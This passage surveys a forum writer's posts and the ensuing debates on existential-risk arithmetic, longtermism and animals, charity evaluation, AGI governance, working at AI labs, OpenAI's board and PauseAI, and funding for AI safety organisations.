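The first, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), examines an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, more than 10^16 lives are at stake. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. But the risk in this estimate is cumulative: it is the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in those billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, it has to be below two in a million per century for humanity to have a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Many effective altruists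 put the current risk above 10% per century. Starting from that level, Bostrom's reduction would require making every century tens of thousands of times safer.

Readers objected to the assumption of constant risk. Dan_Keys imagined a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years, followed by a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01% would achieve Bostrom's whole reduction. Thorstad replied that "assignments of probability are not arguments" and that people who expect risk to fall have to explain why, given that technology drives the risk and is advancing rapidly.

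His second essay is about background risk, the dangers that remain after someone reduces one of them. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes both criticisms in an academic paper and adds that the usual estimates neglect population dynamics.

The second essay's example is a plan to spend $250 billion on cutting the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had valued it by assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At a constant total risk of 20% per century, a civilization that survives this century can expect to last only about five centuries, counting this one, which makes the plan 2,000 times less valuable. On one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models, the cost of saving a year of life rises from $18–50 to $35,000–100,000, while Thorstad's benchmark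 for the best work on present-day problems is $50–200.

If total risk is only 1% per century, the model with the highest biological risk still gives a competitive $13–50. But the low end can't be right, because it is based on a 2% biological risk, which exceeds the 1% total.

The same reasoning applies to Eevee's figure of 100 trillion. If the risk stays at 20% per century, civilization survives four more centuries on average. At 125 million births a year, that would be 50 billion future people.

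Eevee didn't say whether she agreed with the two essays. But in May 2023 she had written that she was "sympathetic to the argument" in a related piece by Thorstad, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Thorstad argues that the higher people think existential risk is, the harder it is to justify astronomical estimates of the value of reducing it, because some other catastrophe will probably follow. In the simplest model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has a tenth of the value of one century, however high the risk is. The journal version, *High risk, low reward*, extends the argument to a range of assumptions. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to assume a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by a very long one with very low risk.

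Thorstad calculated that if value grows quickly, as the fourth power of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth more than 1,000 times the value of the present century. He suggested that his conclusion might hold even then, but a return that large would still be enough to make risk reduction a top priority.

One commenter listed reasons to expect a time of perils, including cheap detection of dangerous germs, settlements too far apart for one disaster to destroy, and aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI. On this view, Thorstad would have to be more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach lasting safety. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance of surviving long enough to reach it, reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe only a hundredfold.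 A reader, mhendric, replied that this changes the case for longtermism, because donors now have to believe both that a technology is very dangerous and that, in good hands, it can remove all the other dangers.

Bentham's Bulldog is right about the arithmetic. With Eevee's figure of 100 trillion people, even a 1% chance of reaching lasting safety gives an expected trillion, 20 times as many as under constant risk. But mhendric's point matters for the choice of cause, because Thorstad thinks the arguments for a time of perils are too weak unless they appeal to AI. If that is right, much of the value of surviving this century depends on AI making later centuries safe, which gives longtermists a second reason to care how AI turns out.

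### Doing without longtermism

By early 2023 Eevee doubted that effective altruists should be promoting longtermism so hard. In *Maybe longtermism isn't for everyone* (2023), she wrote that she used to consider longtermism compatible with many worldviews. She now saw that it was very sensitive to pure time preference (giving less weight to well-being only because it comes later), which some philosophers had begun to defend.

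A pure time preference of 1% a year, for example, has the same effect on the total as a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and shrinks Eevee's 100 trillion future people to the equivalent of 12.5 billion. Greaves and colleagues reject any such preference. They think it clear that one should save two people from torture in a hundred years rather than one person in ten years, whereas someone with a 1% time preference would save the one.

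Eevee proposed promoting the reduction of existential risk as a cause that most people can support, and presenting longtermism separately as a new philosophical idea that people may have good reasons to reject. Reducing existential risk can be justified without counting future generations. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 800,000 of the people alive today. At about $5,000 per life, the usual estimate of what the best global health charities cost to save one, that would justify spending $4 billion.

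Commenters mostly thought she had picked the wrong objection. Helvellyn's impression was that doubts about tractability mattered much more within the movement than time preference did. Erin compared longtermists to people writing flight safety rules before anyone had built an airplane. Nathan Young didn't believe anyone could forecast more than about five years ahead. Harlan answered that some things, such as solar eclipses, can be predicted much further ahead. Ivy Mazzola replied that nobody can interfere with an eclipse, whereas people can undo almost anything done for the future.

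Greaves and colleagues answer the tractability objection with the idea of a persistent state. Wind blows a golf ball unpredictably around a green, but if the ball falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is such a state, so preventing it has a predictable long-term effect. The argument is weaker for s-risks than for extinction, where it is a good answer, because it is much harder to tell which actions today would prevent factory farming in space. The argument also supports Eevee's proposal, since even Young accepted the goal of not dying out in the next five years.

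In her May 2023 note, Eevee wrote that she thought people separated "neartermist" causes, valued mainly for their effects on people and animals alive now or soon, too sharply from longtermist ones. If a cause's value by one standard is independent of its value by the other, or rises with it, at least some causes should do well by both. Yet Open Philanthropy's two grant portfolios didn't seem to overlap.

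The expected overlap depends on how selective people are. If two funders each choose 5 causes independently from a list of 20, there is a 19% chance they have none in common. With a list of 100, the chance is 77%. So a lack of overlap is weak evidence of a mistake.

Her example was cash transfers. In one study, people who received cash from GiveDirectly owned 40% more durable goods than those who didn't. Recipients also invest in schooling and businesses. This raises output and leads to more investment, and the resulting growth benefits later generations. She called this a "just-so story" and didn't think cash was the best longtermist option. She thought growth would reach physical limits within a few thousand years. She also thought AGI was likely to make other ways of promoting growth irrelevant "in the next few decades anyway", although two years earlier she had expected an AI autumn.

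### Comparing longtermist charities

In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), Eevee asked why longtermism had nothing like GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health. To her, funds that made longtermist grants seemed to be telling donors to "just trust us".

Ozzie Gooen answered that a few large funders supplied most of the money, so there were few small donors to advise, and that capable people preferred to make grants or do the work themselves. The field was also friendly, which discouraged candid criticism. Emre kaplan thought that evaluators exist to challenge established charities, whereas effective altruists already ran the longtermist ones. Larks had reviewed AI alignment organizations for years, but found the work painful and couldn't tell how many people it helped.

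CEvans gave a more basic reason, that longtermist work has no concrete feedback. A malaria charity can estimate how many deaths it prevents, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, disagreed because his team can measure how well it finds known viruses in genetic samples. CEvans accepted this but pointed out that linking better detection to a lower risk of extinction takes several more guesses.

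Eevee suggested judging organizations on research quality and workplace culture, and letting donors decide which problems matter. Jason asked how many fields agree on what good research is. Her criteria could identify a badly run organization, but a well-run one may still be working on something useless.

Thomas Larsen, a fund manager, preferred rough numbers and measured projects in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of doom. He estimated that a campaign with a 4% chance of passing an AI law that would cut the risk by one percentage point is worth 400 microdooms, and that a year of work by an average trainee in alignment research is worth 1.6. He called both estimates terrible and noted that a bad law could increase the risk. One microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive, so donors can use the unit without first settling their disagreements about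 the far future, an advantage nobody in the thread mentioned.

### Animals and the movement's new priorities

Eevee herself hadn't given up longtermism. In February 2024 she shared an article by Gary David O'Brien (2024), who argues that the usual case for longtermism applies to animals at least as well as to people. She described her own view as "longtermism is probably true and non-human animals matter morally", but wasn't sure she agreed with the article's conclusions. Animal Ethics, an advocacy group that O'Brien also writes for, funded the work.

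Part of the argument is that there are between 10 trillion and a quadrillion wild vertebrates, or at least a thousand for every person. *Longtermism and Animals* (2026) makes a similar case and argues that it doesn't require giving animals' interests equal weight. With a thousand animals for every person, animals' interests would matter as much in total as people's even if each animal counted for a thousandth as much as a person.

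O'Brien also answers the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had argued that helping people has lasting benefits because they go on to improve the future, while helping farmed animals doesn't. O'Brien accepts this for measures like pain relief on farms. But abolishing factory farming, O'Brien argues, would spare animals far into the future, and society may soon lock in its values about them, for example if a superintelligent AI takes control and enforces the values its designers gave it.

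The article overlaps with Eevee's list of s-risks, since O'Brien warns against taking wildlife to other planets. O'Brien assumes, without defending it, that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. If most wild lives are good, spreading them would be a benefit. The argument about factory farming doesn't need this assumption, so it is safer to build on.

The wider movement has since taken up several of Eevee's 2022 concerns. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes people who expect effective altruism to fade as AI safety becomes a separate field, and others who want to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposes that the movement keep its older causes and also work on making the transition to a world with AGI go well. His list of causes includes s-risks, space governance and the welfare of digital minds. He suggests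 about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones for now, and 30% or more later.

Like Eevee in 2022, he argues partly from neglectedness. But he warns that these areas have few organizations or fellowships to join, so he expects most people to pursue other careers until there are more. This shortage is an obstacle for anyone who chooses s-risks because few people work on them.

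## AI policy, AI companies and money for safety work

### Who should build AGI

In *What kind of organization should be the first to develop AGI*, posted nine days before her July 2022 essay on humanity's future, Eevee asked the Forum this question about a potential arms race. Both respondents thought a race would probably end in disaster whoever won. jimrandomh preferred no race at all, and failing that, an organization with a large lead and a leader able to stop just before building AGI to do more alignment research. This ruled out the US government and American universities, where distant committees make the big decisions, and left only DeepMind. The other respondent half-jokingly suggested the most pessimistic organization available.

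Eevee gave her own view in a comment on another post, after a reader objected to talk of deploying AI "to beat China". She wanted AGI, if anyone builds it, to reflect the best values people have now, which she took to be liberal ones. She thought an organization in the US, the EU, Taiwan or elsewhere in the free world would probably build in better values than one in China. But she said the US government could also use AI systems for oppression, and arguably already does, so she didn't know how large the difference would be. She also said liberal values "seldom include animals", though she thought their foundation in individual rights was sound.

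The reader replied that they, too, would rather see Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of DeepMind control AGI than Xi Jinping, but objected that blaming a country instead of its leaders encourages hostility toward its people. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* goes further, arguing that it is far from obvious which government to prefer. One reply there is that China's system is more opaque, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether its AI is safe.

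In the same comment, Eevee mentioned a distinction that Holden Karnofsky draws in *How to make the best of the most important century?* on his blog, Cold Takes. The "competition" frame treats who develops transformative AI first as what matters most, while the "caution" frame gives priority to whether they do so in a rush. The frames often imply opposite actions, such as speeding up a trusted country's AI research or slowing everyone's down. Eevee thought both were valuable and passed on Karnofsky's warning that most people will drift toward competition. Karnofsky expects this because beating bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal disaster, people are too sure who the good guys are, building AI fast is lucrative, and misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. He still puts serious weight on both frames.

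A made-up example shows what the choice depends on. Let AGI with liberal values be worth 1, AGI with authoritarian values v, and misaligned AGI nothing. Suppose careful development gives an 80% chance of alignment and a 50% chance that a free country gets there first, while racing changes these to 60% and 80%. Then the expected values are:

- careful development: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5v)
- racing: 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2v)

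Racing is better only if v is below about 0.29. So a person can agree with Eevee about free countries and still oppose a race, unless they think authoritarian AGI would lose most of the future's value. Eevee said she was unsure how much value it would lose. The chances of alignment are no easier to estimate. In a survey Karnofsky cites of people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems drastically worsen the future below 5% and others above 95%.

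Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives a later answer to Eevee's question. It argues that if the first AGI project might grow into a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it than a private company or a single state. This fits her preference for free countries, but a coalition would make decisions by committee, which was jimrandomh's reason for ruling governments out.

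### Working at AI companies

Eevee took a firmer position in March 2023, after overhearing someone at a party joke that a friend at a large AI safety organization was selling out because the organization was also making AI more capable. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) argued that people in the movement may criticize organizations but shouldn't scrutinize each other's career choices unless asked. She argued that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job and that unsolicited advice is grating. She also argued that separating "true" safety people from those at the big companies splits the movement for no good reason, since nobody knows which safety strategy will work.

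The post ended at −4 votes, the only negative score on her list of posts. Some readers thought she was defending people who make AI more capable, and she edited the post to say she meant safety staff. In the comments she wrote that it "seems morally wrong" to choose capabilities research at a leading company when most engineers have plenty of alternatives.

The edit didn't address the main objection, which was to her general rule. Jeff Kaufman asked whether she would stay silent if he planned to breed chickens that need less feed so that more people could afford meat, a hard example for someone with Eevee's views on farmed animals. She conceded that her rule covered many careers besides AI safety. Another commenter, levin, applied the rule to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by a major EA donor, which had collapsed in a fraud four months earlier. Levin argued that confronting people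 who worked there, and judging them by their answers, might have been very valuable, and that people acting in good faith would want to know if others thought their work was harmful.

Eevee then narrowed her claim. She wrote that it was fair to tell safety staff that their approach wouldn't work or that they should consider moving elsewhere, but not that they weren't serious about safety. Levin replied, correctly, that this sounded like criticizing. Her remaining claim was a rule about manners, which most of her critics already accepted.

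The harder dispute was over what counts as safety work. Eevee thought some useful roles exist only inside AI companies, such as promoting self-regulation in the industry. Habryka answered that a company can call almost any job "AI safety", including building the systems that train chatbots on human feedback, which might help safety a little and bring in billions of dollars. Eevee had made much the same point in 2021, when she argued that reward modeling adds more to capabilities than to safety, so by her own reasoning a job title is little evidence that the work reduces risk.

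The disagreement has continued. In *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, a critic calls it irresponsible to send people to OpenAI without a warning about its conduct. The job board's manager replied there that they had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety, but that listing a job doesn't endorse the employer. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and argues for working there in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, a commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* called the role defensible but thought it unethical to take any technical job at OpenAI, because the work would end up making AI more capable.

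"Any technical capacity" includes the safety researchers Eevee was defending. The comment criticizes no individual, so it doesn't break her rule, but it conflicts with her belief that some safety work is worth doing inside the companies. That belief depends on safety staff having real influence over what a company builds and when.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

In December 2024 Eevee asked how committed and qualified the nine members of OpenAI's nonprofit board were to ensure that AGI is safe. The only reply came from a commenter who expected almost any director to object if executives described a plan as reckless, but thought executives would rarely describe one that way. The commenter added that the board would hear fewer warnings because many of the employees most worried about AI had left, and that good directors would have to ask questions that management hadn't put on the agenda.

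OpenAI has since restructured. The nonprofit, which used to have complete control, now owns 26% of a for-profit public-benefit corporation. It still appoints all of the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, as another commenter explains under Christiano's statement. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the directors mostly hold this power over themselves.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, describes the committee as four part-time volunteers without permanent staff. OpenAI also remains bound by its "stop and assist" commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. jimrandomh wanted this sort of restraint from the winner of a race. But the nonprofit gave up exclusive control of any AGI the company develops,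 and Microsoft may sell that AGI through 2032.

Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, joined both the nonprofit board and the safety committee. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. The committee's main power is to halt releases, but a commenter noted that most of the danger comes before release, from training models and running them inside the company.

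### Near-term policy and the idea of a pause

Eevee's interest in AI policy began with near-term problems. In *What are the most pressing issues in short-term AI policy?*, Eevee (2020) wanted people in the field to compare causes explicitly. She thought a specific issue, such as fairness in American health care AI, would be easier to judge than fairness in general, and AI policy in international development seemed to her especially neglected. In a related exchange, she questioned who would use such a ranking, since a researcher can choose between fairness and privacy but an engineer has to deal with both in the same system.

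In November 2024 she asked about a much larger policy, the international halt to developing the most powerful AI that PauseAI campaigns for. Her post, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024), has no text beyond its title, so the thread is evidence of other people's views.

MarcusAbramovitch wrote the answer with the most votes. He argued that almost any regulation slows AI down, and that rules such as mandatory safety testing have other benefits. Greg_Colbourn replied that such rules achieve little unless failing a test stops development. MarcusAbramovitch also accused PauseAI of juvenile stunts, such as calling AI executives evil. When asked for evidence, he shared a video in which protesters chanted that two executives were "reckless", and admitted he might have misremembered. Ben_West thought the chant was tame for a protest.

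Matrice Jacobine saw a poor imitation of the climate movement, which could point to a scientific consensus that AI safety lacks. Jacobine also feared that alliances with artists and copyright holders would produce laws against image generators, even though nobody thinks those will end the world. Jason replied that people worried about extinction may be too few to win alone, and that if their allies are strong enough to take over the agenda, the group probably wasn't strong enough to succeed without them.

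Matthew_Barnett made the most useful argument, because he said what would change his mind. Delaying AI also delays cures and economic growth, so he would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but might campaign for one that cut it by 10 points. Two supporters of a pause replied that they expected a cut of about 10 points.

The break-even point is between those figures, even counting only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years. If AI would have saved a tenth of them, a five-year pause would lead to 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of the world's population. To break even, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. The required reduction is far smaller if future generations count too. Jacobine quoted Nick Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk by one percentage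 point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and Barnett wondered how many people in the movement really believe that.

Barnett preferred to discount the future because it is hard to predict. Habryka objected that at a fixed rate of about 0.5% a year, a civilization 10,000 years away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth as much as one today. By the end, the two nearly agreed on a discount rate that rises while the world is changing fast and falls once it stabilizes.

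None of this helps if a pause makes AI more dangerous, and David T warned that a ban on large language models might push companies toward other, riskier designs. Someone can also support a pause but doubt that PauseAI will bring one about. MichaelDickens listed the thin evidence for protests as a reason not to donate, though he still planned to. Seven months later, after reviewing the best studies he could find, he was more confident that peaceful protests work.

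### Who pays for safety work

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons that bring newcomers into AI safety and helps the best participants become researchers. In May 2025 it asked the public for $954,800, enough for a year, and warned that it might have to close. Eevee had given it about $300 the previous December. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, Eevee (2025) asked how it had got into this position, and whether it had lost a major grant or hired eight full-time staff too quickly.

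Apart answered that both were partly true. The Long-Term Future Fund had turned it down because the fund was short of money, even though the fund's reviewer had rated Apart among the top applicants. Apart had also grown as if its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. Money for particular research projects was fairly easy to find, but general support came mostly from three funders. One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn and scared off other funders. Apart denied this, saying Open Philanthropy had only ever supplied a minority of its funds.

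Apart also argued that rejections are a weak signal, since many early investors passed on Airbnb. That is true, but any rejected applicant could make the same argument. Small donors also had no independent evaluator to consult, a gap Eevee had asked about in 2023.

Apart Research had told donors that $120,000 would keep it going with fewer staff. When Eevee posted, Apart had raised $346 on the fundraising site Manifund. The campaign closed in July with $619,921, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised*. That would cover almost eight months of the planned budget. In a later appeal, Apart said it was working at full capacity and had to turn away qualified applicants for lack of money.

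By October 2025 Eevee was more interested in advocacy. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, had shut down, and a post by Tristan Williams blamed donors in the movement for neglecting work that takes policy ideas to Washington. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Eevee (2025) wrote that the post had influenced her. A 501(c)(4) is a US nonprofit that may lobby freely, while an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), may lobby only a little. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no tax deduction, and a reader had to correct Transformer, an AI news site, twice on this point.

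Eevee agreed that individuals should generally give to 501(c)(4)s over charities. The usual reason is that private foundations can do little to fund lobbying, so individuals can fill the gap. But gifts to 501(c)(4)s aren't tax-deductible. For someone who would save 30% in tax by giving to a charity, a $1,000 gift to a 501(c)(4) costs as much as a $1,430 gift to a charity, so the 501(c)(4) has to do 43% more good per dollar to match the charity.

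She then asked which groups would make the best use of more money, because it was hard to tell. Her list, taken from Williams's post, included PauseAI US, the AI Policy Network and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which were all looking for funding. It also included groups that had already received large grants. Donors can find out which groups need money more easily than which are good at lobbying, because they have little evidence of lobbying skill.

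Donors also can't always see who else is funding a group, because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, an AI safety group that wants AI companies to be more transparent, has passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees. Groups friendly to the AI industry also use 501(c)(4)s.

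### AI-generated images

Eevee has also commented on how people in the movement use AI. She dislikes AI images, is disappointed to see them in blog posts and videos, and prefers things that "a person actually made". But she finds opposition to generative AI "often misinformed and disproportionate to its actual impact", and condemns false accusations and campaigns against people who use it. She gave the example of the video maker Hank Green, who she said was still being attacked for a fairly minor use of AI after he had apologized.

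She advised creators to know their audience, since "you can't logic your audience into liking AI images". For those who can't afford an illustrator, she recommended Wikimedia Commons, which has plenty of free photographs of chickens, pigeons and factory farms.
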